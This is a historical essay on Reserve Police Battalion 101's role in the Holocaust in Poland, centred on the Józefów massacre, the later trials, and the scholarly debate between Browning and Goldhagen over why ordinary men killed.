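# Ordinary perpetrators of mass atrocity and the escalation of group violence

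## Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the massacre at Józefów

A perpetrator of mass atrocity is a person who kills, or directly helps to kill, in a genocide or another large-scale murder of civilians. The term does not cover leaders who only give the orders. Most perpetrators whom historians have been able to study closely had led peaceful lives beforehand and were not selected for a talent for violence. Writers on the subject call such people ordinary, meaning only that they did not differ much from the population around them, not that they were innocent or typical in every respect.

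Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 German policemen, is one of the cases scholars have debated most. Most of its men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg with families and civilian trades. They reached the Lublin district of occupied Poland on 25 June 1942. Eighteen days later, on 13 July, they shot about 1,500 Jews, mainly women, children and old people, at the village of Józefów. Over the following sixteen months they took part in shooting tens of thousands more and forced some 45,000 people onto trains, nearly all bound for the extermination camp at Treblinka. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning (1992) reconstructed these events from court files and tried to explain how men like these had come to do this, and so quickly.

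### Why policemen cleared the ghettos

The Order Police (*Ordnungspolizei*) were the uniformed police of Nazi Germany, made up of city, rural and small-town police. The Gestapo and the criminal detectives belonged to a separate branch, the Security Police. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, controlled both branches. The Order Police also kept battalions of about 500 men who lived in barracks and had some military training. Many young Germans joined these battalions before the war to stay out of the army. Once the war began, the army took some of the best units, and the Order Police drafted replacements, at first men born between 1901 and 1909 and later older men. The force grew from 131,000 men in September 1939 to 244,500 by mid-1940.

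Police battalions had already murdered Jews on a large scale during the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. At Białystok, Police Battalion 309 killed at least 2,000 people in one day, many of them by burning a synagogue with the victims inside. But most of the battalions in that campaign were made up of recent young volunteers. The reservists joined the killing later, largely for reasons of manpower.

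Browning estimates that in mid-March 1942, 75 to 80 percent of all the people who would die in the Holocaust were still alive. Eleven months later the proportions had reversed. Most of those killed in between were Polish Jews. Himmler had assigned the killing of the Jews of the General Government, the German-run core of occupied Poland, to Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police chief of the Lublin district. About two million Jews lived in the General Government, nearly 300,000 of them in the Lublin district, but Himmler gave Globocnik almost no men. The extermination camps ran on small staffs, but emptying the ghettos took many men, who had to surround one town after another, drive people out of their houses and force them onto trains. The army was fighting in Russia and could spare nobody.

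Globocnik improvised, drawing on auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited among Soviet prisoners of war and trained at the Trawniki camp. He also had three battalions of Order Police, 1,500 men in all, the largest body of police within his reach. Battalion 101 was one of the three, and it got the work because it was stationed in his district.

### Who the men were

The battalion had 11 officers, 5 administrative officials and 486 non-commissioned officers and men, in three companies. The rank and file were on average 39 years old, and more than half were between 37 and 42, an age group the army considered too old. About 63 percent were working-class men such as dockers, lorry drivers, warehousemen, builders, seamen and waiters. Another 35 percent were lower-middle-class, nearly all of them office workers or salesmen. Two druggists and a teacher were the only professionals in the sample. Hardly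 anyone had stayed at school past fifteen.

Of 174 ordinary policemen whose records Browning could check, 43, or about 25 percent, belonged to the Nazi Party. He found this surprisingly high given Hamburg's reputation as one of the least Nazified cities in Germany, the anti-Nazi politics of its working class, and the men's age, since all of them had grown up before Hitler came to power. He presumes that many had once been Communists, Social Democrats or trade unionists, but the officials who later questioned the men recorded nothing about this.

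The share of committed Nazis was much higher among the non-commissioned and commissioned officers than among the rank and file. Of 32 non-commissioned officers, prewar recruits averaging thirty-three and a half years old, 22 were Party members and seven belonged to the SS. Five of the seven reserve lieutenants were in the Party. The two captains, Wolfgang Hoffmann and Julius Wohlauf, were SS officers in their late twenties. They despised their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, as weak and unmilitary. Trapp, whom the men called "Papa Trapp", was a fifty-three-year-old career policeman and decorated veteran of the First World War. He had joined the Party in December 1932, but the SS had never accepted him.

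During an earlier tour in 1940, the battalion had expelled 36,972 people from western Poland, according to Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*. It had then guarded the sealed ghetto of Łódź under a standing order to shoot any Jew who came too close to the fence, and the men obeyed that order. In May 1941, however, the police command moved nearly all the younger career men to other units and refilled the battalion with draftees. Fewer than one in five of the men who went to Poland in June 1942 had been on the earlier tour. A few more had escorted Hamburg's Jews to Łódź, Minsk and Riga in the autumn of 1941, and at Minsk they had learned from another police battalion what was likely to happen to their passengers. Occupied Poland was new to most of the men. Browning and his chief critic, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, agree that the battalion can represent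 ordinary Germans, though they disagree on other points.

### 13 July 1942

A shortage of railway wagons stopped the transports of Jews throughout the General Government on 19 June. Some trains ran again in July, but repairs still blocked the line to Sobibór, the extermination camp to which Jews from the Lublin district had been sent since May. Browning thinks Globocnik lost patience and decided to try shooting instead. Around 11 July Globocnik or his staff told Trapp to round up the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, about thirty kilometres from the battalion's base at Biłgoraj. Men fit for work were to go to a camp in Lublin, and the battalion was to shoot everyone else.

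Trapp told two of his company commanders the next day. One officer, a 38-year-old reserve lieutenant who ran his family's timber business, refused in advance. Browning calls him Heinz Buchmann, a pseudonym, because he had to promise the Hamburg authorities that he would conceal the names of most of the men. Buchmann told Trapp's adjutant that he would not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and the adjutant put him in charge of escorting the workers to Lublin. The ordinary policemen learned nothing definite, though Wohlauf promised some of his men an "extremely interesting task".

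The battalion set off at about two in the morning and reached Józefów at first light. Trapp, pale and with tears in his eyes, gathered the men in a half-circle. He told them they had a very unpleasant duty, which he did not like himself, but that the order came from the highest authorities. He said it might make things easier to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. One policeman later recalled him saying that the Jews had instigated an American boycott of Germany, and two others recalled him saying that Jews in the village were involved with partisans. Trapp then explained the task and added that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

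After some moments, a man from Hoffmann's company came forward. Hoffmann began to berate him, but Trapp cut the captain short, and ten or twelve others followed. The men handed in their rifles and waited for different work. They and Buchmann were the battalion's first refusers, members of a killing group who decline to kill, evade killing or stop.

Much later argument depends on Trapp's offer, but only two witnesses described it in exactly this form. Several others at first remembered a call for volunteers to join the firing squads, and some, when investigators pressed them, conceded only that he might have made the offer. One of the two main witnesses did not mention "older" men and thought that younger ones had stepped out too. Browning accepts the offer, with good reason, chiefly because sergeants released men from the shooting throughout the day, which they are unlikely to have done so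 consistently without the major's approval. The usual summary, a dozen men out of 500, may overstate how many heard the offer by perhaps a hundred or so, because two platoons may already have been standing guard around the village when Trapp spoke.

Trapp then handed out the assignments. Part of Hoffmann's company sealed off the village while the others searched the Jewish quarter house by house. The searchers had orders to shoot infants on the spot, along with anyone who resisted, hid or could not walk. Some witnesses remembered infants among the dead in the houses, but others insisted that nearly all the men had tacitly avoided shooting them and had let mothers carry them to the marketplace. Many policemen admitted seeing bodies after the search, but only two admitted firing.

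At the marketplace, the adjutant picked out about 300 workers. Meanwhile, the battalion's doctor and a sergeant showed First Company how to aim to kill instantly, and the company left for the forest, where it split into two squads of about thirty-five. A lorry brought roughly as many Jews as the waiting squad had policemen. Each policeman paired off face to face with one person and walked with them into the trees, and the squad fired together on the sergeant's order. By then the second squad was meeting the next lorry. The shootings continued until nightfall, with a break at midday, and at some point the policemen received alcohol.

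During the morning the officers realised that they would not finish the shooting in a day, and Trapp sent Second Company into the woods too. One of its sergeants first repeated the offer to his men, and nobody accepted. Second Company had received no instruction in how to shoot, and its men wounded many people without killing them. Some of the men came out of the forest covered in blood.

Men dropped out at every stage. A former cigarette salesman shot one elderly woman and told his sergeant that he could not go on. A tailor shot in one round, then talked with the mother and daughter who were to be his next victims, learned that they came from Kassel in Germany, and asked to be released. Another man deliberately missed his fourth victim, ran off and sat alone in the woods for two or three hours without anyone noticing. The members of one squad each killed ten to twenty people before they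 asked to stop. Others never asked, but hid in the priest's garden, dawdled over the house searches or tried to look busy around the lorries.

Whether a man was excused depended a good deal on whom he asked. First Sergeant Kammer of First Company found other duties for those who came to him. When two men pleaded with Wohlauf that they were fathers, he told them they could lie down alongside the victims, though Kammer let them go at midday. Browning guesses that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads evaded the shooting or quit, which would mean that a large majority continued to the end.

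The shooting stopped at about nine in the evening, some seventeen hours after the battalion arrived. The policemen had killed about 1,500 people and left the bodies unburied. Trapp had kept away from the forest all day. Several men had seen him weeping in the village, and others resented his absence, since they too found the sight hard to bear. Back at the barracks the men ate little and drank heavily. Nobody wanted to talk about what they had done, and Trapp asked them not to.

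### The following sixteen months

In *One Day in Jozefow*, an essay that preceded his book, Browning writes that he knows of no other commander who allowed his men to stay out of a killing as openly as Trapp did. The battalion did not receive such an offer again. It now mostly guarded people, searched them and drove them to trains, while others did the killing.

The pattern was already visible at Łomazy, where Second Company rounded up 1,700 Jews on 17 August 1942. Some fifty auxiliaries from Trawniki did most of the shooting. When the auxiliaries became too drunk to continue, the policemen took over for about two hours in small rotating squads. Compared with Józefów, about a third as many men killed more people in roughly half the time.

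The battalion then took part in deportations to Treblinka. In August it sent some 5,000 Jews there from Parczew with little shooting. On 25 and 26 August it helped to clear a ghetto of about 11,000 at Międzyrzec, where the Jews who buried the dead counted 960 bodies. That is nearly 9 percent of the people the Germans meant to deport, compared with about 2 percent in the great deportation from Warsaw that summer. Browning attributes the difference between Parczew and Międzyrzec mainly to the ratio of men to victims. The Germans had hardly more men at Międzyrzec for twice as many victims, and they made up the shortfall with brutality. In October and early November the battalion helped to deport another 27,000 people in eight operations.

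Trapp had changed by then, or at least his scruples had proved limited. In late September his superiors in Lublin ordered him to shoot 200 people in reprisal for the death of a German sergeant at the village of Talcyn. He chose 78 Poles in consultation with the Polish mayor, then exceeded the quota by adding 180 Jews from the nearby Kock ghetto.

From October 1942 the men also combed farms and forests for Jews in hiding, under orders to shoot any they found. They called this the "Jew hunt". Usually a small patrol followed a Polish informer to a dugout and killed the people inside. No count of the victims survives. The last large operation came on 3 and 4 November 1943, when SS and police units murdered about 42,000 Jewish labourers in the camps of the Lublin district. At two of the camps, Majdanek and Poniatowa, the battalion lined the routes to the graves, and men of the SD, the SS intelligence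 service, did the shooting. Many of the policemen who had been at Józefów had left the unit by then.

The minimum figures in the appendix to Browning's book, grouped by occasion, come to 38,000 Jews shot.

| Occasion | Jews shot (minimum) | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| Józefów, July 1942 | 1,500 | The battalion |
| Łomazy, August 1942 | 1,700 | Mostly Trawniki auxiliaries |
| Other massacres and ghetto clearances, 1942 | 3,300 | The battalion, in some places with auxiliaries and other police |
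| Searches for Jews in hiding | 1,000 | The battalion |
| Majdanek and Poniatowa, November 1943 | 30,500 | SD men, with the battalion on guard |

The appendix also counts 45,200 people deported. The totals are often cited without the last column. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, for instance, attributes all the shooting deaths to the battalion alone, although the SD shot four-fifths of those victims at Majdanek and Poniatowa. The policemen who guarded the victims and loaded the trains were still perpetrators, because they directly helped to kill.

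### Where the knowledge comes from

Almost everything known about the battalion's inner workings comes from a criminal investigation. In 1958 West Germany set up a central office at Ludwigsburg to coordinate the prosecution of Nazi crimes. Its staff came across the unit while investigating murders in the Lublin district, and in 1962 they passed the case to Hamburg. By early 1967 investigators there had questioned 210 former members, many of them more than once. Unusually, they had the battalion's roster, and most of the surviving members still lived in the city. Browning found about 125 of the testimonies detailed enough to reconstruct events. Few wartime documents about the unit exist, and none of them deals openly with the killing. Jewish survivors could establish dates and numbers, but they did not know the policemen, who left after the killing.

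The men spoke twenty years or more after the events, to people who might prosecute them. Some lied, and many claimed not to have heard Trapp's offer. The law also discouraged them from talking about antisemitism. German courts treated a homicide as murder if the killer had a "base motive" such as racial hatred, so a man who admitted to hating Jews made his own position worse, and a man who described his comrades' hatred could end up as a witness against them. The investigators mostly did not ask about it. The files contain little about antisemitism, but for these reasons we can infer almost nothing from that about how much of it there was. Historians disagree sharply about how far to trust what the men did say, especially about their own reluctance.

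The trials achieved little justice. The first took place in Poland, after a policeman's estranged wife had denounced him and he had named his superiors. On 6 July 1948, a court at Siedlce tried him, Trapp, Buchmann and Kammer in a single day. *The Gustav Wilhelm Trapp Trial on July 6, 1948* (Szurek, 2013) examines the documents. The case concerned only the killing of 78 Poles at Talcyn. Trapp and the policeman were executed that December. Kammer was sentenced to three years in prison and Buchmann, who had refused to shoot Jews, to eight.

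Prosecutors in Hamburg indicted fourteen men from the battalion, three of whom dropped out of the trial because of ill health. In April 1968 the court found the other eleven guilty. It sentenced Hoffmann, Wohlauf and a lieutenant to eight years each and two sergeants to six and five years. The remaining six received no punishment because the court considered them subordinates who had carried out orders, according to JTA's *Eleven Nazi Policemen Are Found Guilty of Wartime Mass Murder of Jews*. Appeals, which ran until 1972, cut Hoffmann's sentence to four years and the lieutenant's to three and a half, and freed both sergeants from punishment. One of the sergeants, according to JTA's *Convicted Nazi Set Free Others Get Light Sentences*, had been "bound by the military discipline which reigned at the time".

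That reasoning does not fit well with what happened at Józefów. Browning points out that the orders to kill the Jews of the village applied to the battalion as a whole rather than to each man. Something other than a direct order therefore kept most of the men shooting.

### Situational and dispositional explanations

Situational explanations attribute people's conduct mainly to their circumstances, such as orders, comrades, war and the roles they occupy, while dispositional explanations attribute it mainly to the beliefs, hatreds or character they bring with them. Hardly anyone who has studied the battalion relies entirely on one kind of explanation, and the same fact can often support either.

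Trapp's remark about the bombs, for example, can be read as a response to the war. His men's own city was under attack, and he may have seized on the bombing as the readiest way to make an awful order bearable to them. But the Jews of a Polish village had bombed nobody, so the remark could only help a man who already counted them among Germany's enemies. On this reading, that belief was what made the order easier to bear, and the war only gave Trapp an occasion to appeal to it.

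The two views differ on what would have happened under other conditions. If the policemen killed mainly because of their circumstances, other men in the same place, with the same officers and comrades, would have killed much as they did, whatever they had thought of Jews beforehand. If the policemen killed mainly because of their beliefs, they would have balked at an order to shoot people they did not regard as enemies, such as 1,500 women, children and old people in a Danish village.

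## Browning's case: group pressure made ordinary men kill

Browning explains the killing mainly by the situation the men were in. In the last chapter of *Ordinary Men*, he asks why most of the battalion became killers while a minority did not. He checks whether each cause that other writers had proposed for Nazi crimes in general applies to these policemen. He thinks nearly all of them explain something, but several cannot have been at work on the morning of 13 July 1942, when most of the men had yet to kill anyone. Group pressure, however, was present from the moment Trapp asked who wanted to step out.

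### Combat, desk work and selection

Soldiers sometimes massacre civilians after hard fighting, when they have lost friends and cannot reach the enemy. One of Browning's examples is My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American troops killed hundreds of people in 1968. The reservists had been through nothing of the kind. A few of the oldest had fought in the First World War and a few sergeants had come from the Russian front, but most of the men had never been in combat. At Józefów they carried out a government policy under their officers' direction, rather than running amok. Killing brutalised them and became easier with repetition, so Browning treats brutalisation as an effect of the first massacre rather than its cause.

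The historian Raul Hilberg and others have stressed how much of the Holocaust was office work. An official who scheduled trains or compiled lists could do his small part without seeing a victim. At Józefów each policeman walked into the trees beside the person he was about to shoot, so distance from the victims cannot explain why he killed there. Distance mattered more later, when other people did most of the shooting.

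The SS did select people to carry out murder elsewhere. Its personnel staff carefully chose the officers of the *Einsatzgruppen*, the mobile killing units that followed the army into the Soviet Union. Only 96 of some 400 people from the "euthanasia" programme, which murdered disabled Germans, went on to the death camps in Poland, and the writer Gitta Sereny concluded that somebody had chosen them with care. Nobody chose Battalion 101 like this. Middle-aged workers from Hamburg were such unpromising recruits that Browning speaks of negative selection. However, the rank and file included many Party members for men of their class, and he suspects that the police favoured such men when they first drafted reservists, though no document confirms this. The officers do not look hand-picked either. Both captains had stalled careers by SS standards, and the man who came to enjoy killing most, Gnade,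 was a forty-eight-year-old reserve lieutenant. Anyone selecting officers for their willingness to kill would probably not have sent Buchmann.

The policemen do not seem to have selected themselves for violence. After the war, the philosopher Theodor Adorno and his colleagues described an "authoritarian personality", submissive to superiors and aggressive towards outsiders, which drew people to fascism. The sociologist John Steiner, who studied men who had volunteered for the SS, thought such traits could lie dormant until circumstances brought them out. These ideas may help explain volunteers, but the reservists were conscripts. The sergeants had joined the police by choice, but they wanted a career in the Hamburg force or a way out of the army. Browning adds that violent men had so many other openings in Nazi Germany that a random draft from the rest of the population might have yielded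 fewer of them than average. No psychologist ever tested the policemen, so this argument rests only on how they were recruited.

### Careers

None of the men who admitted to shooting said that he had done it for his career. Two who refused, however, said they were able to because they had no police career to lose. One, a craftsman with his own business, told the investigators that it did not matter to him if he never rose in the force. Buchmann, the other, gave the same reason and contrasted himself with the two SS captains, young professionals "who wanted to become something". According to Browning, Buchmann was also the only one of these men to raise a more awkward subject, saying that he had already known many Jews through his business.

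Buchmann did not want prosecutors to use his conduct against the defendants, and may have stressed money to make the others look less guilty. The craftsman had no such motive. Captain Hoffmann is the clearest case for ambition as a motive. He suffered from stomach cramps, which Browning thinks the killings at least partly caused. He could have used the illness to get away, but he hid it from his superiors to keep his command and protested bitterly when they removed him. Ambition remains a plausible motive for the officers and for the many men who stayed in the police after the war, but it explains much less about a forty-year-old docker who expected to go home.

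### Punishment for refusing

Defendants in postwar trials usually said they had no choice, because a man who refused would have been executed or sent to a concentration camp. Browning replies that in forty-five years and hundreds of trials, no defendant or defence lawyer had documented a single case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to any such punishment, though the lawyers had every reason to look for one.

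Other researchers have found the same. David Kitterman of Northern Arizona University collected 135 cases in which individuals or groups refused to execute Jews, hostages, partisans or prisoners of war. According to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*, he told a conference in 1995 that none of them had died for refusing. JTA's *Study punctures myth about members of the Nazi SS* describes research on the captured records of SS and Nazi police courts. The records contain no case of anyone sent to a concentration camp for refusing to kill Jews, and the researcher found no evidence that commanders in the field had disobedient men summarily shot.

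Refusing did have consequences, though they were minor compared with what the men had been told to do. The craftsman got extra guard duty and no promotion. A vengeful officer put another man into a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anybody. But Buchmann's superiors called him back to Hamburg in November 1942, made him adjutant to the city's police president and later promoted him. The regime was far harsher with men who urged their comrades not to shoot. They faced courts martial for defeatism and subversion of morale, as Browning pointed out in his part of *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996).

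The men may not have known any of this in 1942. Lawyers call this defence "putative duress", meaning that a man who sincerely believes he will die if he disobeys is under pressure even if he is wrong. Browning accepts that officers in many units threatened their men, but he thinks the defence fails for this battalion because Trapp made his offer in public and silenced the captain who objected to it. Afterwards the men followed unwritten rules. For small shootings, the officers asked for volunteers, or took men they knew were willing or who had not tried to keep out of the way. In large operations they did not force unwilling men to kill, and an officer who tried to do so knew that Trapp would not back him. Nearly everyone still had to guard cordons and help with the roundups.

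The rules depended so much on Major Trapp's indulgence that they could lapse when he was away. Shortly before Buchmann left Poland, the Security Police in the town of Łuków gave him orders when Trapp was not there to protect him, and he led his men to the killing site. But some men in other units refused without a protector. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes a German army battalion whose commander, in October 1941, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One complied at once and another reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to see to the shootings and withdrew to his office.

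The policemen may have obeyed out of respect for authority rather than fear, as the volunteers did in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. Browning thinks this played a part, since Trapp said that the order came from the highest authorities. But Trapp himself was a very weak authority figure, who wept and apologised for the task. Milgram also noticed that people who have done harm prefer to say that they obeyed, because this shifts the blame, and seldom admit that they went along with the others. Several policemen did admit to going along with the others, even though it did not help them legally, which is a good reason to believe them.

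### Indoctrination

Himmler wanted policemen who believed in what they were doing. Basic training in the Order Police included a month of ideological lessons, and afterward officers were supposed to give a weekly talk of thirty to forty-five minutes. In December 1942, Hoffmann, Wohlauf and Gnade each received a book as a reward for their efforts in ideological instruction.

Browning read the surviving teaching material and doubts that it could have turned anyone into a killer. In about two hundred issues of the weekly circulars, he found only two pieces devoted entirely to Jews. One, from December 1941, announced that Europe would be free of Jews by the end of the war. The only article addressed to reservists appeared on 20 September 1942 and assured them that even dull jobs mattered in a total war. By then, the men of Battalion 101 had shot people at Józefów and Łomazy and put thousands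 more on trains. The most thorough pamphlet on race came out in 1943, when hardly any Jews were left in the area the battalion controlled, and it ended by urging readers to have more children. The guidelines on fighting partisans told policemen to kill suspects without mercy, but nothing comparable survives that would have prepared them to shoot Jewish women and children. The *Einsatzgruppen*, by contrast, had two months of preparation and speeches from senior SS men.

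The men had grown up before the Nazis took power in 1933 and knew how German society had viewed murder before then. Browning concludes that propaganda had given them a sense of superiority and what one of their lieutenants called "a certain aversion" to Jews, but had not prepared them to kill.

This is the weakest step in his argument. The circulars show what the police taught, but the men could have picked up contempt for Jews without them, from ten years of newspapers, speeches and public persecution. Browning largely grants this, and he brings racism back in his own explanation.

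### Why it was easier to shoot

Browning's explanation centres on conformity, or doing what one's group does because the group does it. He writes that almost all of the men were horrified and disgusted, at least at first, but most went on to kill because they found it harder to break ranks than to shoot.

Browning gives several reasons why stepping out was hard. The battalion was going to kill the Jews of Józefów whether or not any one man took part, so a man who stepped out left his share of the "dirty work" to his comrades. He would then have to live with them for months, in a country whose people hated him, with nobody else to turn to. His comrades could also take his stepping out as a reproach, as though he thought himself too good for what they had to do.

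Most refusers sensed this and said that they were too weak. This answer offended nobody and usually worked, but it also confirmed the idea that a real man was tough enough to shoot women and children, and it left the killing unquestioned. The men also had to keep weakness distinct from cowardice. One policeman did not step forward when Trapp made his offer because he feared that the others would think him a coward, but he dropped out of his firing squad later that day, after he had at least tried. Another, whom Browning quoted in the 1996 debate, was worried about himself that morning. He had thought that he could cope, and that the Jews would not escape whether he took part or not.

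Many of the men also said they had behaved differently when nobody was watching. They said they had ignored orders to shoot infants or people in hiding during the ghetto clearances, or had let people go while on patrol if no zealous comrade was there to report them. If this is true, it is strong evidence for group pressure, because a man who kills from conviction would do so whether or not others were watching. But a suspect would be likely to tell an investigator such stories, and there is usually no way to check any one man's account.

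Wanting the good opinion of one's comrades does not normally lead a person to murder, but Browning argues that it could here because the policemen placed so little value on the victims' lives. He draws on the historian John Dower, whose work on the Pacific War describes how war and racial contempt reinforce each other. Wartime propaganda divided the world into Germans and their enemies, and years of antisemitism had placed the Jews among the enemies. A policeman could therefore feel that he owed Jews nothing without having mastered Nazi theory.

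The division of labour after Józefów made it even easier for the men to take part, because others did most of the killing. Twenty years later, the men still spoke of the first massacre with horror, but they were oddly detached about the ghetto clearances, even though these sent far more people to their deaths. Browning quotes their usual remark: "I was only in the police cordon there."

### Three kinds of policeman

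The men responded to this pressure differently. Browning distinguishes a core of increasingly eager killers, who volunteered for firing squads and for hunts for Jews in hiding, from a larger group who shot people or cleared ghettos when assigned to but did not seek out chances to kill. The rest, less than a fifth of the battalion, refused or evaded the killing. He gives no figures for the first two groups, and the court files would hardly support any.

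Men moved between the groups over time. Gnade had once hurried his men back from Minsk to keep them out of a shooting, but he later became the most sadistic officer in the battalion. Many policemen who had been sickened in the woods at Józefów casually volunteered for later shootings. So some of the eager killers of late 1942 had not wanted to kill when they arrived in Poland.

### The Stanford prison experiment

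These three groups reminded Browning of Philip Zimbardo's famous prison experiment. In August 1971 Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. He screened out volunteers whose test scores fell outside the normal range and divided 24 young men at random into prisoners and guards. The guards worked in threes on eight-hour shifts. Zimbardo had ruled out physical violence, yet their treatment of the prisoners grew so degrading that he ended the study after six days. He concluded that the prison situation alone was enough to make people who were not sadistic behave this way.

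Browning found an uncanny resemblance between the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the guards in Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment. Of the eleven guards, about a third were cruel and kept inventing new ways to harass the prisoners. A middle group was tough but followed the rules. Two guards, or just under 20 percent, punished nobody and did the prisoners small favours.

Thibault Le Texier, a French social scientist, later went through the experiment's archive and interviewed about half of the participants. His book came out in French in 2018 and in English in 2024, and Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025) summarizes his findings. Zimbardo and his assistants had briefed the guards beforehand on how to treat the prisoners, although Zimbardo had always said that the guards made up their regime as they went along. An assistant also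 reprimanded guards who were not domineering enough. The student who played the warden had run a similar simulation in his dormitory that spring, with nearly the same rules. At least one prisoner said that he had faked his breakdown because the staff would not let him leave. The most aggressive guard, a drama student, had put on a Texan accent and performed for the camera.

The archive also holds a recording of the warden trying to win over a guard who did not want to be tough. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019), in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, counted 57 uses of "we", "us" and "our" in the warden's side of the conversation. He told the guard that the study would help to reform real prisons, and that it would fail unless the guards were harsh. The guard held out, although he remembered feeling badly placed to object to what the others did. On this evidence, people turn cruel when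 a leader persuades them that cruelty serves a good cause they share. Haslam and Reicher (2012) had proposed this account in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, before the archive became available online. Two other mock prisons support it. In one, from 1979, guards behaved like those at Stanford only if the researchers had told them to be authoritarian. In the other, run by Haslam and Reicher, the guards got no such instructions and showed no inclination to cruelty.

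Haslam and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leadership caused the cruelty at Stanford. The sample was small, there was no control group, and young men who sign up for a study of prison life may not be typical. The dispute continues. Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues (2018) issued a joint statement with Haslam and Reicher that called both teams' prison studies valid. When Zimbardo and Haney defended the experiment again in 2020, Le Texier (2020) answered in *The SPE Remains Debunked*, which the journal *American Psychologist* declined to publish, partly because its editors thought it added little of substance.

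Still, nobody can now cite the experiment as proof that a role alone makes normal people cruel. Haslam and colleagues name *Ordinary Men* as one of the books that spread that lesson, and this part of it no longer holds up. The similar proportions among the guards and the battalion were always weak evidence. Two guards out of eleven is a tiny number, and almost any group given an ugly job will contain a few who relish it, many who get on with it and a few who hold back. Losing the experiment as support does little to weaken Browning's account of the battalion, because he drew his three groups from the court files and noticed the likeness only afterwards.

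The new evidence from Stanford shows that the warden offered his guards a cause and pressed a reluctant one to stay involved. Trapp also offered his men a cause, the women and children being bombed at home, but he let reluctant men go, and most of his men still shot. If the leader on the spot pushed so little, comrades or beliefs must have mattered more.

### Antisemitism, guilt and the later editions

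Browning has never denied that the policemen were antisemitic, but he doubts that antisemitism was enough to make them kill. He still holds each killer responsible. Some of the men refused and others stopped, he writes, so the killers cannot plead that anyone in their place would have done the same. Yet he ends the book by asking what group of men could not become killers if these men could. The two views are in tension but compatible, because pressure can be strong enough to sway most of a group and still leave each member able to resist it.

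The afterword he added in 1998 replies to Goldhagen and makes much the same argument as his speech in the 1996 debate, with a slight shift in emphasis. He now described a combination of ideological and situational factors, in which a popular dictatorship and its committed followers harnessed many more Germans who did not share their priorities. He also gave more weight to the regime's legitimacy, since men could feel bound to their unit and their country in wartime without agreeing with Hitler about the Jews.

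His most interesting new evidence concerned fourteen young men in the battalion from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed. They had not grown up with German antisemitism. At Józefów they probably escorted the workers to Lublin with Buchmann, but one German witness recalled that they took part in every later action of their company. Two of them published memoirs that list every small act of defiance against the Germans and never mention Jews. Browning infers that the Luxembourgers killed like everybody else, since they would surely have boasted of refusing. His inference is reasonable, but it relies on one witness's memory and on what the two memoirs leave out.

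Browning wrote a second afterword for the 2017 edition, which surveys twenty-five years of further research, returns to the Luxembourgers and examines photographs of the battalion. He still attributed the killings to several causes. Le Texier's book appeared a year later, and Browning's 1992 passage about Zimbardo's guards remains unchanged.

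## Goldhagen's case: the killers believed the killing was right

Daniel Goldhagen argues that most of the killers had no moral objection to overcome, because they believed that the Jews had to die. He therefore thinks Browning is wrong to ask how men who found the killing disgusting came to do it anyway. In the 1996 debate he published with colleagues, Goldhagen argued that few people doubt that the Hutus who killed Tutsis in Rwanda wanted to do so, and he found it odd to make an exception for the Germans.

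In *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, published that spring, Goldhagen sorts the older explanations by what they imply about a killer's ability to refuse. In these explanations, a man under threat could not refuse, and one in awe of authority or under pressure from his comrades could not bring himself to. A careerist had reasons not to refuse, and an official who handled one small part of the process never noticed that there was anything to refuse. Goldhagen himself argues that the killers consulted their convictions and "did not want to say 'no.'"

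### Three propositions

Goldhagen argues that before Hitler came to power, most Germans had already accepted eliminationist antisemitism, his name for the belief that Jews were a danger that Germany had to remove by whatever means. In his account, the people who killed Jews shared this belief and killed willingly because of it. He also argues that they were representative of German society, so most other Germans would have killed too if they had been in the same units. He therefore uses "ordinary" differently from Browning. For Goldhagen, an ordinary German belonged to "an extraordinary, lethal political culture", a phrase that *Nazis German Perpetrators and Their Motivations* quotes from his book.

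Goldhagen traces the belief to the nineteenth century, when Germans came to blame Jews for almost anything that seemed wrong with the country. Once the idea of race took hold, antisemites concluded that Jews could not change, even by baptism. Goldhagen cites Klemens Felden's study of 51 prominent antisemitic writers and publications from the later nineteenth century. According to the extracts in Library of Social Science's *Goldhagen Notes*, 28 of them proposed a solution to the "Jewish Problem", and 19 of those called for extermination. For the Nazi years, he cites a 1936 Social Democratic report lamenting that antisemitism had spread even to thoughtful party comrades. He also quotes Melita Maschmann, a former member of the girls' branch of the Hitler Youth, who as a child had believed that Jews were wicked because the adults "knew" it, just as they knew that the earth was round.

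Felden's figures show how far the leading antisemites went, but not how many Germans agreed with them. A bigger problem is that Goldhagen defines "eliminationist" broadly. The "solutions" he includes range from the liberal hope that Jews would disappear by assimilating, through expulsion, to mass murder, and he calls these rough equivalents from the antisemite's point of view. It is much easier to show that most Germans were eliminationists in this broad sense than to show that most would have approved of shooting children.

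An essay on the book's reception in Germany, published by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institute, defends Goldhagen on several points but finds his historical chapters the weakest. In *A reply to my critics*, Goldhagen (1996) concedes that the data on German antisemitism are "less than ideal", but insists that his findings about the killers would stand even if he were wrong about the rest of society. The findings about the killers are the stronger part of the book.

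### What a theory has to explain

Goldhagen complains that other writers try to explain only why the men killed and ignore how they went about it. He wants a theory to explain why the men killed although they knew they could decline, why they took the initiative, and why they were zealous and cruel.

Goldhagen counts at least nine police battalions whose men had learned that they did not have to kill. A man who shoots after his commander has offered to excuse him is doing more than obeying. Goldhagen also shows that these men could defy an order that offended them. In January 1943 Captain Hoffmann received a declaration for his company to sign, in which the men promised not to steal, plunder or take goods without paying. He refused in writing because the demand injured his "sense of honor", although his company had by then helped to send thousands of Jews to their deaths. Hoffmann was an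 ambitious officer and hardly typical, but his letter shows that obedience in this battalion had limits, which for him did not rule out mass murder.

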